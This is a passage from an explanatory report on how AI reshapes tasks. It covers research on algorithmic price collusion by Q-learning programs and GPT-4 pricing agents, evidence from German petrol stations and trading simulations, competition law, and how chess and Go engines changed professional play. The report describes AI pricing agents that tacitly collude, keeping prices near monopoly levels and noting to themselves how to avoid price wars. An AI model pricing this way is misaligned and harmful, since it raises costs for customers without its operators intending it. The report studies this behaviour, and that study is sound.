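which is 0 under competition and 1 if the sellers do as well as a monopolist. With an observed profit of 15, a competitive profit of 10 and a monopoly profit of 16, Δ is 5/6, or 0.83. In the main experiment, it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 runs. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random experimenting.

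Δ was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. A 2013 review of laboratory experiments found that people often colluded tacitly with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, though some later experiments found more collusion. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite direct comparisons in which Q-learning programs were often more collusive than people in small markets, and markets that mixed people with programs were more collusive than all-human ones.

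High profits could mean that the programs had learned badly and were missing a chance to undercut each other. To check, Calvano and colleagues waited until both programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, for instance from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, a drop of about 13 per cent. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave the programs no memory of past prices, or made them care little about future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation was keeping prices up.

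### Too slow for a shop

With moderate settings, the programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour and eight years for one that changed it every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before the programs settled, but a firm would still have years of partly random pricing.

Firms could train their programs in a simulation beforehand, as the developers of game-playing programs do. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs that had trained with different partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the new partners learned. Relearning took less than a tenth of the original time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods, during which the firms would lose real profits.

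According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a more advanced class of programs reached collusive prices much faster than Q-learning in the same simulated market, with each program playing its best response to the other, though only in some of the runs. It is also unclear how much the slowness of Q-learning matters in practice, because there is little evidence that firms use it much to set prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

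### Retaliation or unfinished learning?

The more fundamental objection is that the programs may not be retaliating in any useful sense. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the main experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices were high again, and a price war followed a forced cut in 1,013 of the pairs. The researchers then switched off the learning and examined what each program would do in every possible situation.

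In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, forcing one program to raise its price to the monopoly level led the other to cut its price, much as it did when the first program cut its price. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. A seller who wants to keep prices high has no obvious reason to respond to a rival's price increase by starting a price war. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same prices, or the same repeating cycle of prices, so the pair would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had also noticed this recovery, in 92 per cent of their runs, and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

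The most damaging result is that cheating could be profitable. A single price cut lost money in 92 per cent of the pairs, as in the original study. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best long-run plan against each program's fixed strategy, and it raised profits by an average of 17.5 per cent. Retaliation made a single cut unprofitable but left better ways to cheat, which the programs had never tried. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4 per cent.

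This seems to conflict with the original finding that the programs came within 0.2 per cent of their best response on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check considered only one price change at a time, while theirs allowed the program to keep deviating. If they are right, a competitor who looked for a better plan could probably find one, and the high prices would then end.

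Programs can also arrive at high prices without any retaliation. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe how this happens between programs that keep no record of each other's prices. When both charge a low price and earn little, their estimates of what that price earns fall together until both switch to the high price at about the same time. The high price then earns more for each because both are charging it. Eventually one tries the low price, does well and keeps charging it, and the other follows. Their estimates for the low price then fall together again, and both return to the high price. Each program estimates what a price earns from periods when the other happened to be charging the same price, and these linked errors keep both at the high price much of the time.

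Arnoud den Boer and colleagues have shown that prices can also drop and then recover after a forced price cut when the programs' strategies are neither stable nor designed to punish. Seeing this pattern in a test is therefore weaker evidence of collusion than it first appeared.

The high prices also depend on the settings. John Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs end up at the competitive price if they also update their estimates for the prices they did not charge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that allowing 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, lowered their index of collusion from 0.64 to 0.23, which is still above the competitive level. (Their index compares prices, whereas Δ compares profits.) *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a lower bound on the probability that Q-learning sellers end up with high prices, which is evidence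 that the high prices in the simulations are not accidental.

Customers pay the same whether the sellers are threatening each other or have failed to learn, but the cause matters for predicting how long the prices will last and for choosing a remedy. If the programs have each learned to retaliate, replacing one seller may not help, because the newcomer may use the same strategy. If the high prices depend on a particular pair of sellers, a new seller should lower them, at least for a while. In the 2026 replication, swapping partners with the learning switched off lowered the index from 0.67 to 0.13.

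### German petrol stations

German petrol stations are a good test outside the laboratory because they must by law publish their prices, so both rivals' programs and researchers can follow every change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for four kinds of sudden change in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if it showed at least two of the four within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations did, mostly in the summer of 2017.

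A station that adopts software may differ from its neighbours in other ways, such as having a more ambitious owner, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. Head offices often help their stations pay for new technology, and their decisions have less to do with conditions on a particular street. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that adoption raised the margin between the station's price and its costs by about 15 per cent.

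The researchers found no increase in margins at stations with no competitors nearby, which should also have benefited if the software only predicted demand better. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The summary gives that rise as almost 40 per cent, while Assad's early working paper gave 28 per cent for pairs of stations and a webinar by Ershov, hosted by MSI (2024), gave 30 per cent. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but the pattern is the same in every version.

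Response times suggest why all the stations have to adopt the software for prices to stay high. Suppose only one of two stations has it. That station can respond to a price cut within minutes, so its rival gains almost nothing by cutting. But the rival still takes a day to respond, so the station with the software can profit by undercutting it for a day. Prices can stay high only when neither station has time to profit from a cut. Clark and Ershov report that where all the stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price rise, which fits this explanation.

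This is the best field evidence that pricing programs can weaken competition, but it doesn't show how. The researchers did not know which software each station used, and if neighbours had bought the same product, it might have coordinated their prices directly, without any program learning to retaliate against price cuts. Either way, the task of pricing petrol has changed by this report's test, because undercutting the station across the road used to win customers for a day or more and now wins them for minutes.

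### Traders who hold back

Traders with private information can also profit by competing less. If several of them know that a share is worth more than its price, each wants to buy, but their buying pushes the price up and reveals what they know. They would all make more money if they all bought less.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with Q-learning traders. The traders earned profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, and prices reflected the traders' information less well. Dou and colleagues identify two separate causes.

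The first is retaliation. The traders can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price. If it moves further than it would if they were all holding back, they all trade heavily, which wipes out the profits for a time. This works only when others do little random buying and selling. Otherwise the traders can't tell whether the price moved because one of them cheated.

The second cause is a learning error that all the programs share, and it can operate in markets too noisy for retaliation. Suppose a cautious order always makes 5, while a bold one is equally likely to make 10 or 2, an average of 6. A program starts with the correct estimate of 6 for bold orders and moves halfway towards each new result. If its first bold order makes 2, the estimate falls to 4, and the program switches to cautious orders. Once it has stopped experimenting, it places no more bold orders, so it never corrects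 the low estimate. If the first bold order makes 10, the estimate rises to 8, and the program keeps placing bold orders until a run of bad results pushes the estimate below 5. The program therefore corrects estimates that are too high but can get stuck with one that is too low. If every program learns this way, they all become too cautious, which happens to be profitable for the group.

A regulator could weaken retaliation by making it harder for traders to infer what the others did, but that would not reduce the shared error and might make it worse. All of this comes from simulations with very simple programs. It shows that both causes are possible but is little evidence of how common either is on real exchanges.

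### Language models that avoid price wars

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each agent received its costs, the prices, its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of colluding or retaliating. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level.

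The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to much higher ones, with total profits close to a monopolist's. The agents with the first instructions could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. An employer who gave one set of instructions to each of two human managers would probably not expect much difference.

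The agents' notes offer a partial explanation. Agents given the first instructions wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence, such as advice against drastic price drops. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that the notes can raise prices, but weaker evidence that they explain most of the effect, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war.

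Fish and colleagues report in an August 2026 version of the paper that the GPT-4 results hold for the newer GPT-5.2. The results also hold when the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent, which makes it hard to dismiss the high prices as an accident of two programs training together, the main objection to the Q-learning results. Nobody has yet shown that such agents keep prices high in a real market, where costs change and new sellers arrive. But some firms have started to use the technology, and Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

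### Competition law without an agreement

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a response to Dou and colleagues, asks how there can be collusion when their paper denies any agreement or intent. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since economists define collusion by its incentives. But Brown's objection has some basis in law, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. European Union law also covers looser "concerted practices", but it leaves firms free to observe their rivals and adapt to them.

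Recent American cases have therefore depended on what information competitors shared. In August 2024 the Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for using private data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' private data when it recommends rents, and could train its models on that data only if it was at least a year old. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against customers who had sued Las Vegas hotels over their pricing software, holding that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same software. The customers had not shown that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information.

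California and New York have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm to follow the algorithm's recommendations. The law also makes such cases easier to bring to trial, because the complaint no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates among them, and the ban covers landlords who were only reckless about what the software does.

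The leading European case is still *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message that it would cap their discounts at 3 per cent. The EU's Court of Justice held that judges could presume that agencies that knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had distanced themselves from it. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee.

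These rules depend on a link between the firms, such as a common supplier, pooled data or a message. Two firms that each train their own program on public prices have no such link. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most countries. The newer American rules mostly do not prohibit it either.

Some economists want the law to prohibit certain pricing rules instead of communication. Human sellers can hide their strategy, but investigators can run a program in a simulated market and see what it does. Calvano and colleagues suggested that courts could order such tests. The later research shows that a forced price cut could make a badly trained program look like a cartel member, so investigators should also force a price rise and pair the program with unfamiliar rivals. If the program is a language model, they would also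 have to test it with the firm's exact instructions, because a harmless-looking sentence can change the price.

American officials have begun to warn firms that they must understand their own software. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad of the Justice Department in 2026 remarks that Fish and colleagues quote. But a firm that understands that its program keeps prices high by responding to public prices is probably still acting legally, as long as it has no agreement with its rivals.

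## Chess and Go since programs surpassed the champions

In chess and Go, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Programs that train against each other therefore gain nothing by holding back, unlike two sellers, who can both profit by competing less, and the programs keep getting stronger. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and a Go program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Professionals in both games now learn from programs they cannot beat. The rules have not changed, so any change in the task must be in which skills and moves win, how games go wrong, or what people do away from the board.

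### Calculation and judgement

A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, and scores each position where it stops searching. It has to stop early because a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each player already means about 1.5 million positions.

Suppose move A could lead to a score of +3 or −1, depending on the reply, and move B to +0.5 or +0.2. Positive scores favour the engine. A good opponent will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.2, and the engine plays B. If the scores are wrong, the choice may be wrong, however thorough the search was.

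In Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won in 1997, people had written the scoring rules. The simplest rule of this kind counts the pieces:

score = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P

where each letter stands for how many more queens, rooks, bishops, knights or pawns the engine has than its opponent. Strong players helped programmers add terms for subtler features, such as weak pawns. According to Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, a sociological study of professional chess, a grandmaster may calculate 100 positions on a turn and a machine more than 10 million. But grandmasters also know things that they can't turn into rules. One commentator in 2024 said of some weak squares, "I cannot explain but still they're quite ugly." The engines of the 1990s were therefore at their best in chaotic positions and weak in quiet ones that called for a long-term plan.

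Garry Kasparov, the champion who lost to Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½, suspected but never proved that a person had secretly helped the machine. Anicker finds it more interesting that the accusation was plausible in 1997, when a strong player could have improved the machine's moves.

DeepMind's AlphaZero removed that possibility in 2017 by learning its scores instead of getting them from people. It began with random moves and played an enormous number of games against itself. Its neural network estimated the result of each position as a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Once a game had ended with the actual result *z*, training adjusted the network to make

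(z − v)²

smaller. If the estimate was 0.2 and that side went on to win, the error was 0.8² = 0.64, and the adjustment raised the estimate for that position and others like it. The network also learned which moves were worth searching. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on AlphaZero, overtook the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousand times fewer moves a minute.

Until then, people could still contribute judgement that nobody could write down, but self-play produced that judgement without anyone writing it down. The two approaches have since merged. Stockfish, a free engine with a very fast search, added a neural network for evaluation in version 12, in September 2020. That was its largest improvement from one version to the next between 2015 and 2023, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026).

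### Teams of people and engines

Soon after his defeat, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player can consult an engine. The person supplied the plan and the engine checked the tactics. The best-known result came from a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their skill in working with the machines, such as knowing when to distrust one. This was only one tournament, but the result fits the general view at the time that a person with an engine was stronger than either alone.

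Chess engines kept improving after they surpassed the champions, but without a sudden leap. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, tracks the best program's rating on a long-running Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress and was partly due to new hardware.

As engines steadily improve, even a small gain in strength can be enough to turn a human partner from a help into a hindrance. Suppose a player overrules the engine ten times in a game, and a good override gains as much as a bad one loses. If six of the ten overrides are good, the player is helping. If the engine improves until only four are good, the player is doing harm and would do better to accept the engine's moves.

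It is hard to say when this happened. Anicker writes that by 2017, before AlphaZero appeared, human intervention could only make engines play worse, but elsewhere he has people contributing until engines with neural networks arrived. A former challenger for the world title, commentating in 2024, remembered that about ten years earlier he would happily have taken a laptop and his own knowledge into a match against a supercomputer. He now doubted that he could add anything even to a supercomputer. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top players, has said that human players can no longer correct engines. (Go programs have a weakness that people can learn to exploit, which is a separate matter.)

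Such teams still compete mainly in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation allows them to use engines. In recent finals of the federation's world championship, roughly nine in ten games or more have been draws. Either perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, or the remaining mistakes are too subtle for opponents to punish. In both cases, players have little chance to show what they add, so we can't tell from the results whether they still add anything.

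Tournaments between engines have the same problem. If 98 per cent of games between two engines are draws, there is a 13 per cent chance that every game in a 100-game match is drawn. The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship therefore choose openings that give one side a clear advantage, even though good players would try to avoid them. Each pair of engines plays the same opening twice, swapping colours. An engine that wins with the better side and draws with the worse one has shown that it is stronger.

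### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings. For players rated *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Anicker gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached, by Magnus Carlsen, and 3642 as the estimated rating of Stockfish in April 2025. The gap is 760 points, so Carlsen at his best could expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^1.9), or about 0.012. That is a little over one point from a hundred games, the equivalent of two or three draws and no wins.

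This calculation is rough because the two ratings come from separate pools of players. As Ben-Moshe and Genesove explain, results determine only the differences between ratings. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would change the comparison with Carlsen but not the predictions for games between engines. Carlsen would still lose nearly every game, with an expected score of about 0.038 if the engine ratings are 200 points too high by human standards and about 0.004 if they are 200 points too low.

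The same caution applies to the date when engines overtook people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a six-game match doesn't prove that it was the better player overall.

### Openings learned from an engine

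Anicker's study is the fullest account of how superhuman engines have affected professional chess. He spent three years systematically collecting interviews, forum discussions and talks about engines. He also compiled about 271 hours of live commentary, or 2.2 million words, from 11 top events between 2013 and 2024, including five world championships. For most events he chose four or five videos at random, and he couldn't obtain commentary from the 2016 world championship. He searched the commentary for words such as "engine" and "human" and read the surrounding passages.

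This method is good at showing how experts talk about engines, but it can't show how often players do what the experts describe. Some of the counts are also small. Anicker reads phrases such as "practically speaking" as a sign that commentators praise a move cautiously when the engine rates it poorly. Commentators used that phrase this way 24 times, or about once every 11 hours.

The clearest change is in chess openings. Players have always memorised openings, but the lines now come from an engine and can run many moves deep. One French grandmaster faced a prepared sacrifice on move 18 of his favourite opening. Predictable players are vulnerable because an opponent can spend weeks with an engine searching their usual lines for a damaging surprise.

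Memorised moves help only while the opponent plays the moves the engine predicted. After that, the player may have a good position without knowing why it is good. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between players' computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible".

Some grandmasters therefore choose a slightly inferior move to reach a position that neither side has studied. To see roughly why this can help, suppose the engine rates a position as winning, but only if the player finds seven precise moves in a row. A player who finds each move 90 per cent of the time will find all seven only 48 per cent of the time. A quieter move with a lower engine score may well be the better choice for a person. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine scores often have limited practical value for human players because they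 are based on the best continuation.

Players have long beaten opponents by leaving known theory for positions the opponents had not prepared. Now a professional may avoid even the objectively best move, because that is the one the opponent will have studied.

### Accuracy

Chess players and commentators now describe games by their "accuracy", meaning how closely a player's moves match an engine's preferred lines. Anicker says they hardly used the word in this sense a few years ago. A mistake is a move that lowers the engine's score for the position a little, and a blunder lowers it a lot.

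Players with high accuracy are usually strong, but the score of an old game can change when a new version of the engine comes out. Easy positions also produce high accuracy, as when two players repeat a memorised line and agree to a draw. Deliberately avoiding the engine's preferred move in the opening counts as an error, even if the choice wins the game. Anicker thinks such choices may explain a puzzling finding by Merim Bilalić and colleagues that elite players have become slightly less precise in the past few years. Neither he nor Bilalić's team tested this explanation.

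Over a longer period, agreement with engines has clearly risen. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes work by Anthony Strittmatter and colleagues on 125 years of professional games. Players born later matched the engine's choice on a larger share of moves, and the rise was steeper among those born after about 1980, who were still young when strong programs became common in homes. Some of this younger group's agreement may come from imitating engines. But agreement was already rising among players who never saw an engine, so it must also measure a skill that people were improving on their own.

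Historical games have lost some of their value to professionals. Keymer considers them too inaccurate to matter for current practice. Rival schools of play have also faded, since everyone can consult the same few engines. This access has probably helped young players, who no longer need decades of experience to find out which old ideas work. In 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became the youngest world champion ever, at 18.

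### More draws at the same ratings

Engines could have made people better at chess without raising their ratings. Ratings measure players against each other, so they don't change when everyone improves together.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for such a hidden improvement in 3.9 million slow, or "classical", chess games played from March 2015 to November 2023. About 24 per cent of games were drawn before the pandemic, with no upward trend, and about 28 per cent after it. Strong players draw more often than weak ones, so more draws could mean better play. Players' ratings hardly changed, with the median falling from 1951 to 1928.

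The rise was not due to a different mix of players. Among pairs who had met both before and after the pandemic, with the same player having White, draws again rose by about four percentage points. After the pandemic, players rated 2000 drew as often as players rated 2144 had before it, and those rated 1700 drew as often as players rated 1906 had, so the weaker players seem to have gained more.

Ratings don't change when equal numbers of wins and losses become draws. For example, a hypothetical player with 40 wins, 24 draws and 36 losses scores 52 points from 100 games, with each draw worth half a point. If two of the wins and two of the losses become draws, the score is still 52.

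The timing of the extra draws fits the release of Stockfish 12, a much stronger free engine that anyone with a computer could learn from. Better play through engines is a reasonable explanation, but Ben-Moshe and Genesove had only the results of games and could not see the moves or who used an engine. Millions of people also took their chess online during the pandemic, which could have changed how they prepared or how willing they were to accept a draw.

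There is also some evidence that players are becoming more alike. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), groups of online players who had received more engine feedback used a narrower range of openings (correlation −0.59). This doesn't prove that the feedback was the cause, because people who analyse their games a lot may differ in other ways. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style.

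Fashions in chess openings changed before engines existed, so a change in openings does not by itself prove that engines caused it. According to Olson (2026), in *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026*, White began by advancing the king's pawn two squares in 93 per cent of recorded games in the 1860s and in about 42 per cent by the 1940s.

### Engines in the toilet

A phone can now play chess at grandmaster level, so anyone who can use one unobserved for a minute during a game can cheat. In July 2019, somebody photographed Igors Rausis, a grandmaster in his late fifties whose rating had been climbing remarkably fast, using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. Under Suits's definition, which requires players to follow a game's rules, Rausis had stopped playing chess. The international chess federation, FIDE, banned him for six years and took away his title.

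A strong player who cheats doesn't need much help from an engine. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studies how much is enough by simulating games with Stockfish at reduced strength, in which a cheat can use a full-strength engine for a limited number of moves.

Cheating on only a few moves per game is hard to detect from the moves alone. If an honest player matches the engine's first choice on 55 per cent of moves, a 40-move game will contain 22 matches on average, with a typical variation of about 3.1. A cheat who uses the engine for every move has 40 matches, which is almost impossible by chance. One who uses it for three moves gains only 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 matches on average, because some of the three would have matched anyway. It would take about 49 such games for the excess to reach three times the typical variation, and by then the cheat may have won several tournaments.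 A federation that checks thousands of honest players will also find a few whose records look just as suspicious.

Suspicion can therefore last for years without proof. Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in September 2022 after losing to the American grandmaster Hans Niemann and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board. He sued, the parties settled in 2023, and nobody has published proof that he cheated in that game. Organisers now search players with metal detectors and often delay the broadcast of the moves so that accomplices can't follow the game live. Before engines, a cheat needed help from a stronger player, and a world champion could hardly have found one.

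### Shuffled pieces

Players can also escape engine preparation by changing the starting position. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed shuffling the pieces behind the pawns before each game. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, 6 squares left for the queen and 10 ways to place two knights on the remaining five squares. The king and rooks then fit in only one way, which gives

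4 × 4 × 6 × 10 = 960

starting positions. Nobody can memorise deep lines for all of them, especially if the organisers draw the position shortly before the game.

Chess960, which randomises the starting position, resembles the proposal to hold batch auctions on stock exchanges. Both change the rules to make one advantage worthless, so that an older skill decides the outcome again. Chess960 has gained more acceptance than batch auctions. FIDE recognised a Chess960 world championship in 2019, and in 2025 a privately financed series attracted most of the world's best players, with Keymer winning the first event. The classical world championship still starts from the usual position, and Carlsen declined to defend that title after FIDE refused his request for more games and faster ones.

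Shuffling the starting position protects players from memorised lines, but engines still influence how they play. Players who have studied with engines for years bring ideas learned from them to any starting position. One such idea is pushing the pawns at the edge of the board to squeeze an opponent, which grandmasters adopted almost at once from AlphaZero and Leela. Shuffling also doesn't make cheating with an engine any less effective.

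### An audience that knows more than the commentators

At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without an engine and gave what they called the human view. Viewers with a computer at home could see at once when the commentators were wrong. From 2014, broadcasters showed a bar beside the board indicating which side the engine rated as better and by how much. The commentators can see the bar but not the engine's moves, so their job is now to explain why the bar has jumped.

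The evaluation bar lets people follow a game without being good at chess. A beginner can see a champion's blunder several minutes before the champion notices it. Anicker argues that broadcasters have built on this by making chess more dramatic, with shorter games, on-screen heart rates, and a booth where players can confess their worries to the audience during a game. Some people who aren't especially strong players now earn a living by presenting games well with an engine's help. One elite player said he wouldn't have entered the 2024 qualifying tournament for the world championship if he couldn't make videos about his games.

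### Go after AlphaGo

Hand-written rules never worked well in Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. Programs surpassed the best human players later in Go than in chess, and much more suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and by 2017 professionals had superhuman programs to study with.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, covering only the first 60 moves of each game. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own choice. The quality of human moves stayed fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to produce never-before-seen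 sequences of moves earlier in the game.

Before AlphaGo, new moves in Go scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than moves that followed earlier games. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to 0.09.

Shin and colleagues found strong evidence that Go players learned something more general than a list of the program's moves. The quality of play rose even among the 60 per cent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, when nobody could have memorised the position because 99 per cent of games are already unique by move 21. And it rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line. One weakness is that the study rated moves with KataGo, which is much like the programs the players learned from. But KataGo beats every human, so its ratings are a reasonable guide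 to which moves win.

Players can adopt many new moves without adding variety if they all adopt the same ones. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. Before a strong program became publicly available in February 2017, the four most popular patterns made up 8 to 13 per cent of all those played. Their share then rose to as much as 37 per cent. One pattern that professionals had almost never played before soon accounted for 18.7 per cent.

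Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by squaring each pattern's share and adding the results. This sum is 1/n when *n* patterns are equally popular, so its rise from about 0.005 to 0.05 means that variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6 per cent of those played by the bottom tenth. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later part of the game, where preparation can't help. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) likewise finds that agreement with AI moves grew mostly in the first 50 moves.

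The change looks smaller over a longer period. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in opening moves. New openings had multiplied rapidly in the early 20th century, and many openings had disappeared during the Cold War. Beheim connects a recent loss of variety to the merging of many small groups of players into a few large ones, which would be expected when players from different countries meet often and share ideas online.

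The two results are compatible because they cover different moves. Beheim's main measures use the first two moves of the game, which usually go near two of the corners whether a person learned from a book or a program. Choi's group studied the moves that follow within a corner, where players have far more choices and the programs overturned much of the accepted wisdom. AI seems to have left the first moves much as they were and changed the details of corner play that professionals used to spend years learning.

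### Fights that stay open longer

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, October 2026) looks beyond the opening and measures how entangled a position is. It treats groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network. The link between two points is strong if they are close together and if placing a stone at random changes KataGo's forecast of who will own both. "Tension" is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, and it grows when many points are strongly connected at once. If four groups form two separate pairs, with links of strength 1, the tension is 1. If all four are linked to each other at that strength, a single move can affect all four, and the tension is 3.

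Professional Go games after 2016 had more tension than earlier ones, almost as much as games between strong programs. Better play alone does not explain the increase, because among modern players of different ranks, tension fell as players improved. Beginners had the most because they start fights everywhere and leave them unresolved. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that professionals have learned from programs not to settle positions too early. People still make more errors as the number of open fights grows, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

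But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs such as Crazy Stone had started to improve at about that time. Those programs still needed a large handicap to beat professionals, so professionals are unlikely to have learned from them. Online play and the mixing of national styles that Beheim describes are likelier causes of the early rise. AlphaGo is a much more plausible cause of the peak in 2016–2019. With only about 150 games for each four-year period, the data can't separate the two influences cleanly.

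### Whether it is still the same game

Someone who learned chess in 1980 could play in a tournament today without needing anything explained, because two people still face each other and the one who makes the worse mistakes still loses. Stafford argues that chess is thriving because people enjoy playing it and care about the effort that others put into it. More people play than ever, including many more young players and girls. The human world championship also draws larger audiences than before, even though engines play better moves, which suggests that spectators want more than the best moves.

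This is a good argument that the purpose of chess has survived, but the task could still have changed. A fairer test is whether the old advice still works, and for amateurs it mostly does. Bringing out the pieces quickly, keeping the king safe and checking for threats before moving win as many games at a local club as they did in 1980. An engine can help amateurs learn faster by finding their mistakes after a game, but they are still learning the same things.

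A professional who wanted to reach the top in 1980 would have been told to study the great champions, understand a few openings deeply and trust their own judgement of a position. A player who followed that advice today would lose too many games in the opening. Professionals now choose openings based on what their opponents are likely to have prepared with the same engines, and much of their work is deciding which of an engine's ideas they can remember and handle. The task has changed qualitatively for professionals but barely for amateurs, much as trading has changed for market makers but not for long-term shareholders.

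The change in Go is similar to that in chess and perhaps a little larger, because Go professionals seem to have changed how they play in the middle of the game as well as how they prepare. The programs' role is less certain, because some of the change started before they were good enough to cause it.

Chess professionals kept their audience even though they no longer play the best chess. Anicker doubts that this would happen in medicine. A patient who needs an X-ray read wants the right diagnosis and has little reason to care how hard the radiologist tried.

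## Hidden information and exploitable players

Poker programs now beat the best professionals without seeing their faces, mainly because the programs' play leaves opponents so little to exploit. Chess and Go players can see the whole board, but poker players can't see each other's cards, so the game had seemed to depend on reading people, a skill machines lacked. A good player noticed a trembling hand or a bet made a little too quickly.

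In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest example, a player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. This is an equilibrium strategy, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by switching to another. A player who instead chooses paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, can be exploited. An opponent who always plays scissors will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of the stake per round.

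That quarter is the strategy's exploitability. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, let *v* be the average result that equilibrium play guarantees, and let u(σ, τ) be the average result of strategy σ against strategy τ. Then

exploitability of σ = v − min u(σ, τ),

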